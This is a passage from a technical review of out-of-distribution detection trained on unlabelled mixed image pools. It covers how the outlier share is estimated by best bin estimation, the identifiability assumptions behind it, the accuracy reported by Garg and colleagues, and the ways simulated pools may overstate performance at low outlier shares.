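3. Compute a_pool / a_in at every threshold.
4. Choose the threshold where the ratio plus a margin for sampling error is lowest, and report the ratio there as the ID share.

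The margin prevents the method from choosing a threshold that only a few images pass. Suppose π = 0.1 and there are 10,000 held-out images of each kind.

| ID images accepted | Outliers accepted | Pool images accepted | Estimate of π | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 0.4 points |
| 80% | 2% | 72.2% | 9.8% | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 3.9 points |

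The loosest threshold gives a precise but wrong answer, and the strictest gives a correct but noisy one. At a 90% confidence level, the method's margins are about 2.9, 3.4 and 27 points, so it picks the middle of these three thresholds.

Garg and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size if some threshold lets through a fair share of ID images and no outliers, a condition they call a pure top bin. Without such a threshold, the method overestimates the ID share and underestimates π. Apart from sampling error, then, the method gives a lower limit on the share of images that don't come from the labelled distribution.

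#### Why the data alone can't settle the share

A pool of 9,000 pictures of cats and dogs and 1,000 of bridges can equally well be described as 8,000 ID images plus 2,000 draws from an "outlier" distribution that is half bridges and half ordinary cats and dogs. Both descriptions give the same pool, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

The usual solution is to assume what Blanchard and colleagues call irreducibility: the outlier distribution must not itself be a mixture that includes some of the ID distribution. Of all the descriptions that fit, the one with the largest ID share is then correct. This rules out the odd description of the bridges, but real outliers can violate the assumption. If every kind of ID image is at least a fifth as common among the outliers as among the ID images, perhaps because the pictures are tiny and blurred, the lowest possible ratio is 0.9 + 0.1 ×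 0.2 = 0.92, and the estimate converges to π = 0.08 instead of 0.1. Even under irreducibility, an estimator may converge arbitrarily slowly, which is why Garg and colleagues make the stronger assumption of a pure top bin.

Regrouping can reduce the error when irreducibility fails. It picks a small region of very ID-like images and counts any outliers there as ID, so the remaining outliers are all outside the region by definition. In the example, a region with 10% of the ID images might contain 2% of the outliers. Counting these as ID changes the true outlier share from 0.1 to 0.098, a much smaller error than accepting an estimate of 0.08. The labelled sample must change to match, usually by copying some pool images from the region into it. The right number of copies depends on the unknown number of outliers in the region, so the correction is only approximate.

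Known classes in a different style cause a larger error in the other direction. Bai and colleagues' three-part pool is 40% ordinary ID images, 50% ID images under covariate shift and 10% outliers. If a classifier can tell the shifted images from the labelled ones, best bin estimation could count them with the outliers and put π as high as 0.6. For a web scrape full of cartoon cats, the method estimates the share of images that look unlike the labelled set rather than the share that are OOD.

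#### How accurate the estimates are

Networks also memorise their training data, so with longer training, a classifier that separates labelled images from pool images learns to assign the pool's ID images to the pool, and the estimates get worse. To counter this, Garg and colleagues estimate the ID share on held-out data in each epoch, drop that fraction of the training pool, starting with the images that look most ID-like, and train on the rest. They first train on the whole pool for 100 epochs, because early estimates of the ID share are often close to one and would lead them to discard nearly all of it.

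They tested this on mixtures with equal shares of the two classes. With a ResNet, the estimate was off by 2.6 percentage points when five CIFAR-10 classes were positive and the other five negative, and by 7.8 points for dogs and cats. Best bin estimation without the alternating steps was off by 9.1 and 17.6 points on the same tasks, even though they used the true labels to decide when to stop training. An error of 2.6 points hardly matters at π = 0.5, but if the error were as large at π = 0.05, it would be about half the true value.

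The alternating procedure also cleans a pool, and it resembles LoD. Both treat the pool as one class and images with a high loss as suspect, but LoD splits the losses with K-means, while Garg and colleagues remove an estimated share. The procedure would be an obvious comparison for SAL and Medix. Both papers cite this line of work but exclude it because it separates outliers from ID images without also learning to classify the ID images. That is a weak reason to leave it out as a filter, since SAL and Medix also filter first and train the final detector afterwards.

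### What the simulated pools leave out

All the sweeps over π use pools that researchers blended from curated data sets. The ID images come from the same CIFAR training set as the labelled ones, so the Huber model holds almost exactly. The outliers mostly come from one other data set, and a detector can succeed by recognising that data set's style. The LoD paper's splits within a single data set remove this shortcut, which may be why most methods have much higher error rates on them.

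Katz-Samuels and colleagues draw each pool image independently, so at π = 0.1 the number of outliers in a batch typically varies by about three either way. Shuffling a mixed data set produces nearly the same batches, so the objection by Abbas and colleagues to fixed ratios within each batch is weaker than it sounds.

The experiments do differ from a real pool in the number of distinct outliers. The training set has roughly 208,000 outliers from the 300K extract. At π = 0.05, 50 epochs make only about 62,500 draws from them, so the network rarely sees an outlier more than once or twice, but it sees each ID image in the pool nearly 50 times. A real pool of 25,000 images with the same share would have just 1,250 outliers, and training would repeat each of them 50 times. The published results at low shares are therefore probably optimistic for small pools, whose outliers would be much less varied.

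Independent draws also don't reproduce any clustering of outliers in time. Outliers in a real log may arrive in bursts, for example when a camera slips out of position for an afternoon. A pool from one month may contain hundreds of nearly identical outliers and none of the kind that appear the next month.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned their models with known outliers, but they also describe a method that needs none. It picks the model that accepts the fewest images from a mixed validation pool at a fixed ID acceptance rate. They prove that this works with enough data, although the error again grows as 1/π. Suppose one model accepts 40% of outliers and another accepts 10%. If outliers make up 10% of the pool (π = 0.1), the shares of pool images the two models accept differ by three percentage points. At π = 0.01 the difference is only 0.3 points, about the same as the sampling error with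 5,000 validation images, so choosing between them is close to guessing.

The methods have the least evidence supporting them when outliers make up a small share of the pool. None of the sweeps above goes below π = 0.05, although a classifier in a stable setting could easily receive fewer than one unfamiliar image in a hundred. The factor of 1/π in the theory and the falling purity of the candidates both suggest that performance gets worse at lower shares, but neither shows how fast.

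A more realistic test would use a scraped pool with an unknown share of outliers. SC-OOD is closer to this because its known classes are in the pool by accident, but its images still come from a curated collection and are mostly OOD. Scoring a test on a scraped pool doesn't require sorting all of it. If people check 1,000 random images and find 100 outliers, they know π to within about one percentage point, without assuming irreducibility or a pure top bin. They can also use those 100 outliers for tuning. At π = 0.01, they would find about ten, which is too few for tuning but enough to show that the pool is outside the range measured here.
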